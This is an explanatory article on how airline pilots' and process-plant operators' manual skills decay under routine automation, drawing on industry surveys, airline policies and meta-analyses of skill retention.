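# Decay of manual flying and operator skills under routine automation

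## What has been automated, and what does it mean to lose a skill?

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use. It matters most in jobs where people supervise machines that do most of the work. An airline pilot spends most of a flight watching automatic systems steer the aircraft, and a chemical plant operator spends most of a shift watching automatic controllers hold the process steady. Both must still take over by hand when those systems fail or a situation arises that their designers did not plan for.

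In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring an automated process may be a novice again when they have to take over. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

### One flight, stage by stage

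Four systems do most of the automatic flying on an airliner. The autopilot controls pitch (nose up or down) and roll (bank), and on some aircraft yaw as well. Autothrust, called autothrottle on some types, sets engine thrust to hold a speed or a vertical profile. The flight director shows the pilot which pitch and bank to fly but doesn't move the controls, and the pilot either follows its cues by hand or uses them to check the autopilot. These definitions follow *Criteria for Operational Approval of Auto Flight Guidance Systems* (1997), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The fourth system, the flight management computer, handles navigation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes how pilots enter a whole route in advance, after which the computer calculates distance, time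 and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one waypoint to the next.

Before departure, the pilots type in the route. On the runway, autothrust may set take-off power, but a pilot steers and lifts the aircraft off by hand, usually with the flight director showing the pitch to hold. The autopilot can take over soon afterwards. An airline pilot writes in Air & Space's *Let George Fly the Plane* that the company's minimum height for engaging it is 200 feet, but that most colleagues wait until they are much higher.

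According to SKYbrary's *Autopilot* (2022), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, autothrust keeps adjusting power during the climb and holds the programmed speed once the aircraft levels off. In the cruise, the flight management computer supplies the track and the autopilot flies it. On many aircraft, a separate alerting system monitors the engines and other equipment, identifies failures and recommends a response. The pilots still have plenty to do, but little of it involves the control column. The aircraft stays at its altitude until someone sets a new one on the autopilot's panel. Pilots select headings to avoid bad weather and edit the stored route when air traffic control changes the clearance. They are also supposed to check the computer's work, for instance by comparing a new course with the chart.

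The computer also calculates where to begin the descent, and the crew is expected to check the result with an informal calculation. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every thousand feet, so an aircraft at 30,000 feet should start down about 90 miles out. Autothrust then reduces power and the autopilot takes the aircraft down, levelling off where the clearance requires it.

Near the airport, the instrument landing system guides aircraft to the runway with two radio beams, the localizer for the centreline and the glide path for the angle of descent. The autopilot can follow both, but the *Air & Space* pilot reports that most pilots switch it off and fly the approach and landing themselves. Thick fog is the main exception. SKYbrary's *Autoland* (2022) explains that in an automatic landing the pilots lower the flaps and landing gear, watch, and step in only if a system fails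 or an emergency arises. After touchdown, some aircraft keep themselves straight on the runway, while others need the pilot to steer.

Older jets are less automated than modern ones. Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022) counts three generations of flight guidance in airline service, and the oldest, on early A300s, automates only lateral navigation.

A pilot usually takes over by pressing a switch on the control column. What the pilot then has to do depends on which other systems are still running. With the autopilot off but the flight director and autothrust on, the pilot moves the controls to follow the flight director's cue. With all three off, the pilot has to read the raw data (the basic instruments), work out the correction, make it, and set the thrust. People call both manual flight. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance to airlines on controlling an aircraft's path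 and energy, also uses the term for flying with the autopilot on while the pilot handles the thrust. So if we know only that a pilot "flew the approach manually", we don't know which skills the pilot practised.

### The same arrangement in a process plant

The basic automatic device in a process plant is the controller. A level controller on a storage tank measures the height of the liquid, compares it with a target and opens the outlet valve a little if the level is too high. Other controllers do the same for temperatures and flows. The operator sets targets, watches the displays and answers alarms. Automation may cover only some phases of the work. Bainbridge gives the example of a plant where normal running and shutdown are automatic, while the operator handles start-up and abnormal conditions.

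Controlling a process by hand is hard because the plant responds late. An experienced operator can bring a temperature smoothly to a new level with a few well-judged valve movements, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too much and makes the temperature swing. A fault can make this harder, because a controller that keeps compensating for a slow leak or a fouled pipe can hide the trouble until it is too large to compensate for. The operator then takes over a process already well outside its normal state. Automatic shutdown avoids this problem where shutting down is cheap and simple, but it is not an option for an aircraft in flight.

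### Hand control and cognitive flying skill

Hand-control skill means scanning the instruments and moving the controls to hold a flight path or a process value. For example, a pilot on a raw-data approach notices the aircraft drifting above the glide path, lowers the nose and reduces thrust slightly, then checks whether the correction is enough. A process operator uses the same kind of skill when bringing a temperature up by hand.

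Cognitive flying skill is the mental work of flying without automation. A pilot with no map display who uses two radio beacons to work out where the aircraft is and what it must do at the next waypoint is using cognitive skill, even if the autopilot is holding the wings level. So is a pilot who sees two altimeters disagree and must decide which is wrong. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a Honeywell study for the FAA, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) worked with experienced Airbus and Boeing pilots to identify ten such skills: collecting information, assessing it, integrating it, interpreting it, estimating, predicting, comparing, planning, communicating, and building a mental picture of the situation. They acknowledge that definitions vary. The FAA, for example, treats communication as a separate kind of skill and counts programming the flight computer as a physical one.

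In practice the two kinds of skill work together. The FAA gives the example of a pilot who descends and turns by hand to join the localizer. The pilot's hands move the controls, but the timing depends on mentally combining airspeed, altitude, bank and pitch with the distance from the beam and how fast the aircraft is approaching it.

The distinction is still useful because different machines replace different parts of the job. *Operational Implications of Automation in Advanced Technology Flight Decks* (1992), from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, separates an inner loop of aircraft control, which exercises physical skill, from an outer loop of monitoring, which demands mental skill. Engineers automated the inner loop first, with gyroscopes that kept the aircraft steady. Autopilots that could follow radio beams came next, followed much later by computers that managed the whole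 route. The introduction of flight directors also raised the worry that a pilot with a ready-made cue to follow might lose sight of the raw data behind it.

A pilot who turns off only the autopilot takes back only part of the old job. The pilot moves the controls by hand again, but the flight director still calculates the corrections and the flight management computer still does the navigation.

### Five explanations for a poor takeover

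Suppose a pilot disconnects the autopilot at 3,000 feet and then flies a ragged approach. The pilot may have lost skill, but there are at least four other possible explanations, and each would call for a different remedy.

If the pilot used to fly such approaches well and no longer can for lack of practice, that is skill decay. Showing this requires two measurements of the same person on the same task, a good one early and a worse one later, with little practice in between. Studies of working pilots sometimes lack the early measurement. Casner and colleagues instead asked their 16 airline pilots about their past training. All 16 said they had received considerable practice at hand flying on raw data. Only 13 said the same about dealing with puzzling instrument indications, so if one of the other three failed to diagnose a faulty instrument, the cause might not be decay.

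A pilot who performs a skill poorly may have lost it or may never have learned it well. Training records and early test results can help show which is true, but comparing younger pilots with older ones cannot, since the two groups may have trained differently. Bainbridge raised this problem for industrial plants in 1983, when many of the people monitoring automatic systems were former manual operators whose successors would never have had the same practice. The *Air & Space* pilot, who spent five years hand-flying a turboprop with no autopilot, has a similar doubt about newcomers who start in highly automated jets. A weakness that is equally common in pilots with and without a long break from flying also may not result from skill loss. Half of the 24 pilots in the study by Lubold and colleagues had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern (the loop an aircraft flies while it waits),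 and this was unrelated to how long they had been away from flying.

Sometimes a pilot still has a skill but needs a few minutes to recover it. A single test cannot distinguish this kind of rustiness from a more lasting problem, so the pilot has to repeat the task several times in one session without coaching. If the first approach is poor and the third is normal, the pilot was rusty; if the third is as bad as the first, the problem is more lasting. (Casner and colleagues use "rustiness" differently, for hand-control errors that are small rather than short-lived.) Rustiness can still do harm, because a real failure may allow only one attempt.

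Reluctance to take over is a matter of choice and shows up as delay. An instructor can test for it by ordering the takeover in some simulator runs and leaving the decision to the pilot in others. A pilot who flies well when told to take over, but leaves the autopilot on too long when free to choose, has kept the skill. Counting how often people fly by hand will not reveal reluctance, because employers' rules also affect how often they do it; the FAA warns airlines against policies that require automation too much. Bainbridge knew of a plant with the opposite tendency, where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Reluctance could still turn into decay if a pilot who doubts their own flying avoids practice and gets worse.

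Finally, the pilot may fly well but not know what the aircraft is doing, because they have stopped following it. Bainbridge writes that a person in active control keeps in mind a set of predictions and decisions about the process, which takes time to build up. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who takes over suddenly has no time to do this. One test is to stop the simulator just before the takeover and ask where the aircraft is, which automatic modes are active and what should happen next. Another is to give the pilot a few minutes to look around before handing over control. If that alone fixes the ragged approach, the pilot's manual skill was not the problem.

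### Why supervising differs from staying away

The classic experiment on instrument flying measured what people forgot after stopping completely for four months. A pilot who uses the autopilot every day is still working, however, and Casner and colleagues point to two ways such a pilot can stay in practice. Many airlines let pilots turn systems off now and then, and standard procedures require them to check the automation as it goes along. The rough descent calculation is one such check, and it gives a little practice in cognitive skill if the pilot actually does it.

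Watching is a weaker form of practice than doing, however. It doesn't exercise manual skills, and its value for mental skills depends on whether the supervisor works out what ought to happen next and compares that with what the machine does. Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked their pilots what they were thinking about. With the automation fully engaged, the pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, which still left them with much more contact with flying than someone on leave would have. Bainbridge is less hopeful about monitoring in general. She cites vigilance research showing that after about half an hour, even motivated people can no longer effectively watch a display on which little happens. She adds that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

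The practice that remains is also uneven. The *Air & Space* pilot, who flew long international routes, often made only two take-offs and landings a month. That practice was still regular, whereas navigating without the flight management computer may not come up for years. Experiments on complete breaks may therefore exaggerate the loss in tasks that pilots still perform on most flights, and understate it in tasks that a pilot with an unbroken career has not done by hand since training.

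## How much hand flying do airline pilots still do?

On a typical short flight, the autopilot is off for about four minutes. In *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, Barry (2018) of Cranfield University in England used data from flight data monitoring, an airline's routine analysis of recorded flights to find deviations from its limits. The data covered a year of flights by one fleet of Airbus A319s, about 14,000 flights averaging just under 72 minutes in the air. Nearly 80% had about four minutes with the autopilot off, counting both departure and arrival, and 95% had less than seven minutes and 20 seconds. A few had much more, because of training, a technical fault or perhaps a pilot who wanted to practise.

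Even four minutes may overstate the practice pilots get. Barry's count doesn't separate raw-data flying from flying with the flight director and autothrust on, and it covers only one short-haul fleet. *Flying the Needles* (2016) notes that long-haul crews have fewer chances to fly by hand because they make only a few flights a month.

### What pilots report

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, sent a questionnaire to more than 8,000 people in the industry. IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020) reports the answers of 5,650 pilots, 56% of them captains, though many skipped the later questions. Almost half (46%) said they fly fewer than five sectors in a typical working week. If each sector offers four minutes of hand flying and two pilots take turns, five sectors give each pilot about ten minutes a week.

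After take-off, pilots commonly engage the autopilot no lower than 400 or 500 feet above the ground. Many wait until the first level-off or until they climb through 10,000 feet. On the way down, most disengage it at a set height, generally about 1,000 feet, if weather and traffic allow. Others do so when they meet the localizer or the glide path. IATA gives no counts for these answers, and individual habits differ widely. One pilot flies every departure by hand to 15,000 feet and every arrival by hand from 5,000 feet. Another says colleagues always keep the autopilot on from 200 feet on departure to 500 feet on arrival.

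The share of approaches that pilots fly with less automation depends heavily on which systems are off. Of 3,113 pilots, 1,650 (53%) said they fly no approaches with the autopilot, autothrust and flight director all off, and another 554 said they fly 5% or 10% of approaches that way. With the autopilot and autothrust off, 1,375 of 3,155 (44%) said none. With just the autopilot off, 614 of 3,276 (19%) said none and 526 (16%) said all. Pilots probably interpreted the last question differently. Most landings end with a pilot flying by hand, so those who answered "none" presumably left out the final minute or two, while those who answered "all" may have counted it.

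Hand flying in the cruise is rare. Only 168 of 3,778 pilots (4%) reported recent experience of it at high altitude, largely because the autopilot is mandatory in the upper airspace where aircraft cruise with reduced vertical spacing. Simulators do little to fill the gap, since only 542 of 3,058 pilots said their manual flying training covers the cruise, while 2,918 said it covers approaches and go-arounds (abandoned landings). Of 3,358 pilots, 1,068 named high-speed, high-altitude handling as an area where they felt least competent, second only to failures affecting the flight controls (1,503). Pilots with little practice or training in the cruise may never have acquired the skill, so their doubts are poor evidence of skill decay.

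Refresher training adds a modest amount of practice. Of 3,031 pilots, 27% said manual flying takes up less than a tenth of this training, and 33% said between a tenth and a fifth. Most of those who gave a time said it was less than an hour per session, typically about 30 minutes. Another 307 said their airline doesn't specifically train manual flying. Some complained that compulsory exercises fill the sessions, so ordinary hand flying gets whatever time is left.

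### Why pilots' own accounts are weak evidence of skill

In the IATA survey, 68% of 3,358 pilots rated their manual flying as good or very good, 29% called it average, and fewer than 4% called it weak or insufficient. IATA compared these ratings with grades from airlines where instructors score pilots against a set of competencies, and concluded that pilots rate their manual flying more highly than the grades justify. But it published no figures for the grades and doesn't say whether the graded pilots had answered the questionnaire.

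Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They rated their own skill highly but performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence. Werfelman (2017), in *Maintaining Manual Skills*, describes what appears to be the same group and reports that about three-quarters of them said they practised often. Pilots can also judge themselves harshly, and neither kind of self-assessment can replace a test. In a 1998 Australian survey cited by Gillen, 43% said their skills had declined.

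The IATA survey's respondents chose to take part, which may have biased its results. Pilots who enjoy hand flying may have been more likely to answer, which would exaggerate how much practice goes on, but so may pilots with a grievance against a restrictive employer, which would exaggerate the restrictions. There is no way to tell which effect was larger. Of the original respondents, 45% had either stopped answering before the question about approaches with all three systems off or skipped it, and those who answered it may have cared more about the subject. *Flying the Needles* avoided some of this bias by testing 126 randomly selected pilots.

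IATA's survey is more useful as a description of pilots' habits and company rules, which pilots are in a good position to know, than as a measure of skill decay. None of its 42 questions asked pilots whether their own flying had got worse, although some volunteered that it had, and IATA didn't test anyone's flying as part of the survey. IATA therefore went further than the data when it concluded that the survey confirmed a degradation of skills among "a significant number of pilots".

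### What airlines allow

Airline policies on manual flying vary widely. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), reports that some European airlines require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. The IATA survey found the same range worldwide. Of 4,044 pilots, who could tick more than one description, 2,358 said their airline encourages manual flying when weather, air traffic control and workload permit, and 1,238 said their airline wants the autopilot on as soon as possible after take-off and off as late as possible. Just 507 said their airline encourages manual flying with no limits beyond the regulator's, and 232 said it has no policy.

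Airline policy on manual flying varies widely by region. IATA asked pilots whether their airline's policy "allows and supports" manual flying without any limitations, and those in Europe were more than four times as likely to say yes as those in the Middle East and North Africa.

| Region | Pilots answering | Said yes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Europe | 1,584 | 57% |
| North America | 222 | 55% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 697 | 38% |
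| Africa | 195 | 38% |
| North Asia | 111 | 31% |
| Asia Pacific | 1,020 | 29% |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 67 | 25% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1,346 | 13% |

Because of these differences, the worldwide totals depend on who answered. The Middle East and North Africa accounted for about a quarter of the pilots who gave a region, and North America for only 4%. The survey therefore provides little evidence about pilots in the United States. Lowy (2016), in *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp*, reports that two of nine U.S. airlines visited by federal auditors discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

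Reported practice follows the same pattern. In Europe, 943 pilots reported recent hand flying during the approach, and 877 ticked "during take-off and landing only". In the Middle East and North Africa, the figures were 406 and 938. At least 1,863 pilots worldwide must have ticked both boxes, so the word "only" is not strictly accurate.

Many airlines allow only limited hand flying. Some let pilots switch off the autopilot but require autothrust to stay on. Others require the flight director throughout, or allow raw-data approaches only in good visibility. A common rule forbids hand flying above 10,000 feet. In the Middle East and North Africa, 725 pilots said their airline allows flight with the autopilot off, but 87 said it allows the autopilot, autothrust and flight director all to be off. In Europe, 658 said their airline allows all three to be off. By contrast, a few airlines require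 pilots to disconnect autothrust whenever they disconnect the autopilot.

Airlines may also discourage hand flying even when their written rules allow it. One pilot said of the company's policy on manual flying, "It allows but does not support." Others described instructors who advise against hand flying, or managers who disapprove of approaches with autothrust off even though no rule forbids them.

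### Why pilots leave the autopilot on

Most of the reasons pilots give for not flying by hand are sensible. When IATA asked pilots when they would avoid it, about 4,300 wrote an answer. They most often mentioned bad weather (1,620 times) and poor visibility (1,417), followed by traffic (700) and fatigue (567). Company policies also focus on weather and visibility, but pilots put more weight on traffic and fatigue than their employers do. Fatigue matters most for long-haul crews, who may make one of their few landings of the month at the end of a night flight.

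These reasons explain why a pilot skips practice on a particular day, but not why someone would almost never practise, since most of them don't apply at a quiet airport on a clear morning. Pilots tend to attribute that to their employers. When asked to rank the factors that may degrade manual flying, 1,129 of 3,203 pilots (35%) put policies that favour automation first. (IATA's table prints this as 5.25%, which doesn't match its own count.) Lack of practice came first for 23%, fatigue for 17% and overreliance on automation for 11%.

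Flight data monitoring (FDM) is a more personal deterrent, because the safety department may contact the crew if a recording shows, for example, excessive speed on the approach. A slightly untidy hand-flown approach is more likely to cross a limit than one flown by the autopilot, so pilots who practise risk a phone call, a warning letter or worse. "FDM is used to punish pilots," one respondent wrote. Another reported many sackings over 15 years at an airline that penalised small deviations. Pilots at other airlines said that their manuals encourage hand flying, but that any recorded event during it would count against them.

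These comments show that pilots at some airlines fear monitoring, but IATA didn't count how many do. In its survey, 37% of 3,452 pilots said they had at some time been reluctant to disengage the autopilot. Their reasons included fear of punishment, fatigue, weather, disapproving captains and a lack of confidence after too little practice. A first officer who wants to fly by hand may need the captain's agreement.

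Lack of confidence seems to play a smaller part when pilots lose track of what the aircraft is doing with the autopilot on. In that situation, 79% said they would keep the automation engaged until they had recovered. Of the 2,718 who gave reasons for this, 96% wanted to reduce their workload and 6% lacked confidence in their manual flying. Keeping the autopilot on can be good judgement here, as long as the automation is not causing the confusion.

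### What training managers report

Airlines do not always know how well their pilots fly by hand. Working with Kathy Abbott of the FAA, Sunjoo Advani, president of the training and simulation firm International Development of Technology, surveyed heads of training, training managers and chief pilots, and presented the results at a training conference in 2025. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade report on the presentation, 30% admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual flying proficiency. All the European airlines claimed to know. Advani doubted some of these answers because the airlines said their safety departments did the monitoring, and he would have expected the training departments to do it.

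Ninety per cent of the airlines said they give manual flying specific attention in simulator training. Only 17% confined it to the simulator, and every European airline said it uses both simulators and line flights. Most favoured practice on line flights but disagreed on whether any of it should be mandatory. Their comments repeated two complaints from the IATA survey, that pilots fear being flagged by flight data monitoring and that many airlines discourage or forbid practice. They added that less experienced pilots, who have the most to learn, practise less than experienced ones.

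This was a tiny survey. Halldale gives the number of airlines as 22 in one place and 23 in another. The percentages fit 23 better, since 30% and 17% would then be seven airlines and four. With so few airlines, "100% of European airlines" may mean only a handful of companies. The managers were describing their own programmes, which they had little incentive to call poor. Advani's firm works in training, so it has a commercial interest in the problem too. These limitations don't make the answers wrong.

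Advani also described flight data from a large airline outside Europe, where 25 to 30% of pilots began making large rudder inputs after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Halldale's summary calls these inputs excessive and cyclic. The landings that followed were not necessarily recorded as bad. These data are more informative than self-ratings because they record what pilots did with the controls, but they are a single measurement at one airline, with no earlier record of the same pilots, so they can't show skill decay.

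The presentation also reports that Advani's team asked a senior examiner to fly straight and level in direct law, a degraded mode in which the pilot's inputs go to the control surfaces without the usual computer corrections. The examiner struggled. This example has a similar limitation, because direct law is rare and a pilot could hand-fly every approach in the normal mode without practising direct law.

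Two surveys may provide better figures. Advani announced a completely anonymous survey for 2026, but no results had appeared by early December of that year. The FAA's *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2021) set out a plan to ask US airlines how they had acted on the agency's advice about manual flying, and no results from that have appeared either.

### The case against practising with passengers on board

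Airlines that restrict hand flying have a serious argument, since the autopilot flies precisely and frees both pilots to watch the traffic, the route and the aircraft's systems. Barry points out that accident rates have fallen sharply with each new generation of aircraft, and that each has usually been more automated than the last. Automation is probably an important cause, though not the only one. An airline that asks its pilots to switch it off gives up some of that protection on a real flight to maintain skills they may never need.

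Hand flying adds work, much of it for the second pilot. The pilot flying can select a new heading by turning a knob when the autopilot is on, but normally asks the second pilot to do it when flying by hand. The second pilot must also handle the radio and checklists while watching the flight path more closely than with the autopilot on. IATA's survey respondents said this can overload the second pilot and make monitoring less effective. Of the 3,731 pilots surveyed, 82% said hand flying affects crew coordination. However, IATA didn't ask whether the effect was good or bad, and 77% said automation affects coordination too.

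Airspace design adds to the difficulty, since modern arrival routes can demand exact turns, heights and speeds, and noise rules leave less room for error near cities. EASA accepts the need for practice but wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may fly by hand on commercial flights. In its 2021 notice, the FAA expected future airspace to offer fewer opportunities for manual flying. Some airlines also worry about passenger comfort, which several pilots regarded as a poor reason to let a safety skill fade.

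Supporters of more practice reply that crews can choose when to do it. The two pilots can agree before the descent which systems to switch off, and when to switch them back on if the work builds up. Bad weather, a crowded airport or a tired colleague would rule out practice. Supporters also argue that part of the extra load comes from unfamiliarity. One pilot blamed the load largely on crews not flying by hand often enough, and another described a moment of confusion over who should operate which switches. If supporters are right, the load on the second pilot should shrink with practice.

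Pilots could practise hand flying only in the simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody and instructors can stage failures that no crew would try with passengers aboard. Pilots in the IATA survey were divided on whether this is enough: 1,632 disagreed that simulator training can compensate for a lack of manual flying on the line, and 1,161 agreed. Advani objects that simulators are forgiving and lack real weather, traffic and fatigue, so they build less confidence. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, urges its members to fly by hand regularly, even up to cruising altitude, according to Flying's *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills*. The union is also campaigning against single-pilot airliners, so it has another reason to stress what human pilots contribute.

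Neither side has good figures on the drawbacks of practising. IATA asked how often in the past five years hand flying had led to an unstable approach, meaning one outside the airline's limits for things like speed and rate of descent. Many pilots said never, and others blamed poor planning, late instructions from controllers or badly managed automation. But one said there had been no such cases because nobody at the airline flies by hand. A fair test would compare hand-flown and automated approaches by the same pilots in similar weather. Airlines already record the data for this, and EASA advises them to use monitoring to weigh the benefits of manual flying against its drawbacks. But where pilots expect punishment for deviations, there may be too few hand-flown approaches to compare.

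## How do unused skills fade?

Psychologists measure skill decay by training people on a task, testing them, keeping them away from the task and testing them again. They have done this with typewriting, juggling, first aid, steering a dot on a screen and many other skills. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many such studies, all found that people lose skill on average, but their estimates of how much and how fast differ.

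### What an effect size means

One experiment counts errors and another measures seconds, so nobody can average the raw scores. Meta-analysts first convert each result into a standardised effect size, usually written d:

d = (average score at the retest − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores differ from one another. Suppose trainees average 80 points at the end of a course, with a standard deviation of 10, and 70 points six months later. Then d is −1. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 84% of the trainees scored higher at the end of the course than the average trainee did six months later. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

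Even specialists misread these numbers. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) reported an effect of −1.4 after more than a year without practice. This means that the average person had fallen below about 92% of the scores people had at the end of training. The paper instead described the average person as "performing at less than 92% of their performance level", which suggests a much milder loss.

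An effect size also can't show whether a loss is dangerous. If all the trainees finish with nearly the same score, the standard deviation is small, so a trivial drop produces a large d. A pilot whose flying has slipped by one standard deviation may be well within the limits for an approach or well outside them.

### Three meta-analyses

Arthur and colleagues pooled 178 results from about 50 articles and found an average effect of −0.95. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, later repeated their calculation on studies from the same period but kept only skills that involve movement, which excluded tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. The table compares the original figures with Tatel's accuracy figures.

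| Retention interval | All skills: number of results | All skills: effect size | Movement skills: number of results | Movement skills: effect size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 | in next row | in next row |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 | 91 | −0.13 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 | 9 | −0.75 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 | 14 | −0.66 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 | 67 | −0.71 |
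| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 | 2 | −0.18 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 | 6 | −1.12 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 | 7 | −2.51 |

(The −1.4 comes from the text of the 1998 article, whose own results table gives −1.27.)

In the original figures, the length of the interval hardly matters after the first day. People tested within a week had lost more than people tested one to three months later. Arthur and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between interval and effect size, but they calculated it from just these eight rows. Without the first row, which covers three results and 45 people, the correlation is about −0.07.

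This is probably because different rows contain different tasks. Tatel suggests that people forget artificial material like nonsense syllables within days, which would make the loss at short intervals look larger. For movement skills alone, there is almost no loss in the first week and a large loss after six months, though only 13 results cover those longer intervals.

Wang's 2010 dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which Wang and colleagues turned into a book chapter in 2013, covered only training relevant to workplaces. The average effect across 111 results from 35 manuscripts was −0.38, less than half the 1998 figure. Loss was minimal within a day (−0.08) and ranged from −0.24 to −0.84 at longer intervals, with no clear linear trend. But a regression that accounted for other factors linked longer intervals to greater loss. The two meta-analyses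 shared only eight articles. Wang's had no results beyond 180 days, so it can't show what happens after a year.

Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is the newest and largest of the three, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, all on skills with a movement component. They fitted a line to the loss over time instead of sorting the intervals into groups. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy, and by 0.06 for both speed and scores that combine the two. Without regular use, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for combined scores.

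These figures are not a reliable timetable for pilots, because few studies cover long breaks. In Tatel's dissertation, on which the 2025 review builds, 44% of the retention intervals were shorter than a week and only 14 out of 493 were longer than a year. The straight line also predicts an implausible accuracy loss of 2.12 standard deviations at 24 months. The average gain from training was only 1.49, so people would end up worse than before they started. Either forgetting slows down or the few long studies used skills that fade unusually fast.

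Tasks also differ widely from this average. The length of the interval accounted for only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results and 5% in speed results. Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks, by 0.11 standard deviations a month. For military and transport tasks, the group closest to flying, the difference was 0.16, although that figure comes from only 66 results. An occasional chance to perform the task also slowed the loss of accuracy, by 0.06 a month. Most airline pilots get at least that much practice at hand flying.

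### Overlearning

Overlearning is continuing to practice a task after a person can do it correctly. A trainee who needs ten attempts to get a procedure right and then does five more has done 50% overlearning. The extra attempts may not improve the trainee's score that day, but they can make the skill more automatic and slower to fade. In a 1992 meta-analysis, James Driskell and colleagues found that overlearning improved retention by 0.63 standard deviations.

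Arthur and colleagues found almost no benefit from overlearning, but they had little data on it. Of their 178 results, 148 included no information about overlearning, and the rest covered a narrow range. They also doubted whether overlearning is distinct from ordinary learning. People often keep getting faster and working with less effort after their accuracy stops improving, so practice after the first perfect attempt may just be more learning.

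More practice seems to help people retain both hand control and procedures. In *Effects of Task Organization, Training Time, and Retention Interval on the Retention of Skill*, Naylor, Briggs and Reed (1962) gave people different amounts of training on a tracking task combined with a procedure, and retested them after one or four weeks. Those with more training lost less of their tracking skill and left out fewer steps of the procedure.

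Two people who pass the same test may not retain a skill equally well. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Harry Bahrick in which people with earlier training remembered more later, even though everyone had been equally proficient when training ended. A pilot with years of hand flying may have a similar advantage over a newcomer who flies just as well on the day of the check.

### Tracking and procedures

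A pilot who follows the glide path by hand gets continuous feedback, because the needle shows within seconds whether a correction was too large. A pilot who has lost some of this skill will make clumsier corrections, but can see each error and adjust the next correction, in effect practicing during the test itself.

A forgotten step in a procedure often has no such cue. Someone who skips the third of eight switches may set the last five without noticing anything unusual, and trying again doesn't help if they can't remember what is missing. A written checklist supplies the cue if the person remembers to use it and it covers the situation.

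Feedback offers less protection when it arrives slowly, as it does in a chemical plant, or when the first clumsy correction is enough to cause an accident.

Several early experiments found that people retain tracking better than procedures, and reviewers came to treat this as settled, but the meta-analyses disagree. Arthur and colleagues expected continuous tasks to be retained better, but found more loss on them (an effect of −1.04) than on procedures (−0.71). Their continuous group included problem solving as well as tracking, and about 70% of its results came from mainly mental tasks, so this was a poor test of hand control. Wang found less loss on continuous tasks (−0.30) than on procedures (−0.44). The meta-analyses call fixed procedures "closed-looped" and continuous tasks "open-looped", roughly the reverse of how engineers use the words.

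Tatel found no difference between the two kinds of task in accuracy and an insignificant one in speed. Skill on continuous tasks faded more slowly only in the combined scores, most of which came from medicine and dentistry. Many real jobs also mix the two kinds of task, which makes them hard to classify. The feedback explanation is plausible, and Wang's figures support it, but the advantage of tracking is less certain than the older reviews suggest. Part of that advantage may come from people relearning during the retest.

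### Physical and cognitive tasks

Arthur and colleagues found more loss in cognitive tasks, which depend on things like perception, problem solving and decisions, than in physical tasks, which depend on things like strength and coordination. The average effect was −1.15 for cognitive tasks and −0.75 for physical ones. Similarly, Wang found the most loss in tasks with moderate cognitive and minimal physical demands, and the least in tasks with strong physical and minimal cognitive demands. Tatel and Ackerman left out tasks with no movement, so their results can't confirm this comparison.

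One advantage of cognitive skills is that people can practise them in their heads. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people rehearsed mentally during the break, so their figures show how much skill people lose without that practice. Pilots who still do the rough descent calculation may lose less than those figures imply.

Wang and Tatel both found that people generally retain complex tasks better than simple ones, perhaps because complex tasks take more effort to learn. But the complex tasks in Tatel's data were also more often real-world tasks, so it's unclear from those data whether complexity or the real-world setting explains the better retention.

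### Similarity between training and test

People remember more when the test resembles the training, because familiar surroundings and equipment remind them of what they learned. Arthur and colleagues found a larger difference for this factor than for any other: −0.94 when the conditions matched and −2.07 when they didn't. However, only four results, covering 98 people, came from conditions that didn't match, and a change of room was enough for a study to be classified that way.

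The direction of the effect is plausible, but the estimate of its size is unreliable. The effect is still a problem for people who learn to take over from automation in a few standard exercises, because a real failure may come with different alarms at a different stage of flight. If they then handle the takeover badly, the cause may be the unfamiliar situation rather than time away from the task.

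### Long retention and quick relearning

The classic example of a lasting skill comes from a 1962 experiment by the psychologists Edwin Fleishman and James Parker. Over several weeks, they taught people a tracking task that simulated an aircraft intercepting a target, in which people used a control stick and rudder pedals to cancel errors on a display. *The Doing*, a review of retention research (Gawron, 2019), reports that Fleishman and Parker retested tracking after 1, 5, 9, 14 and 24 months. People had lost almost nothing after 14 months and only a little after 24, which they recovered within minutes of starting again. Tracking performance at the end of training predicted later performance better than the length of the break did.

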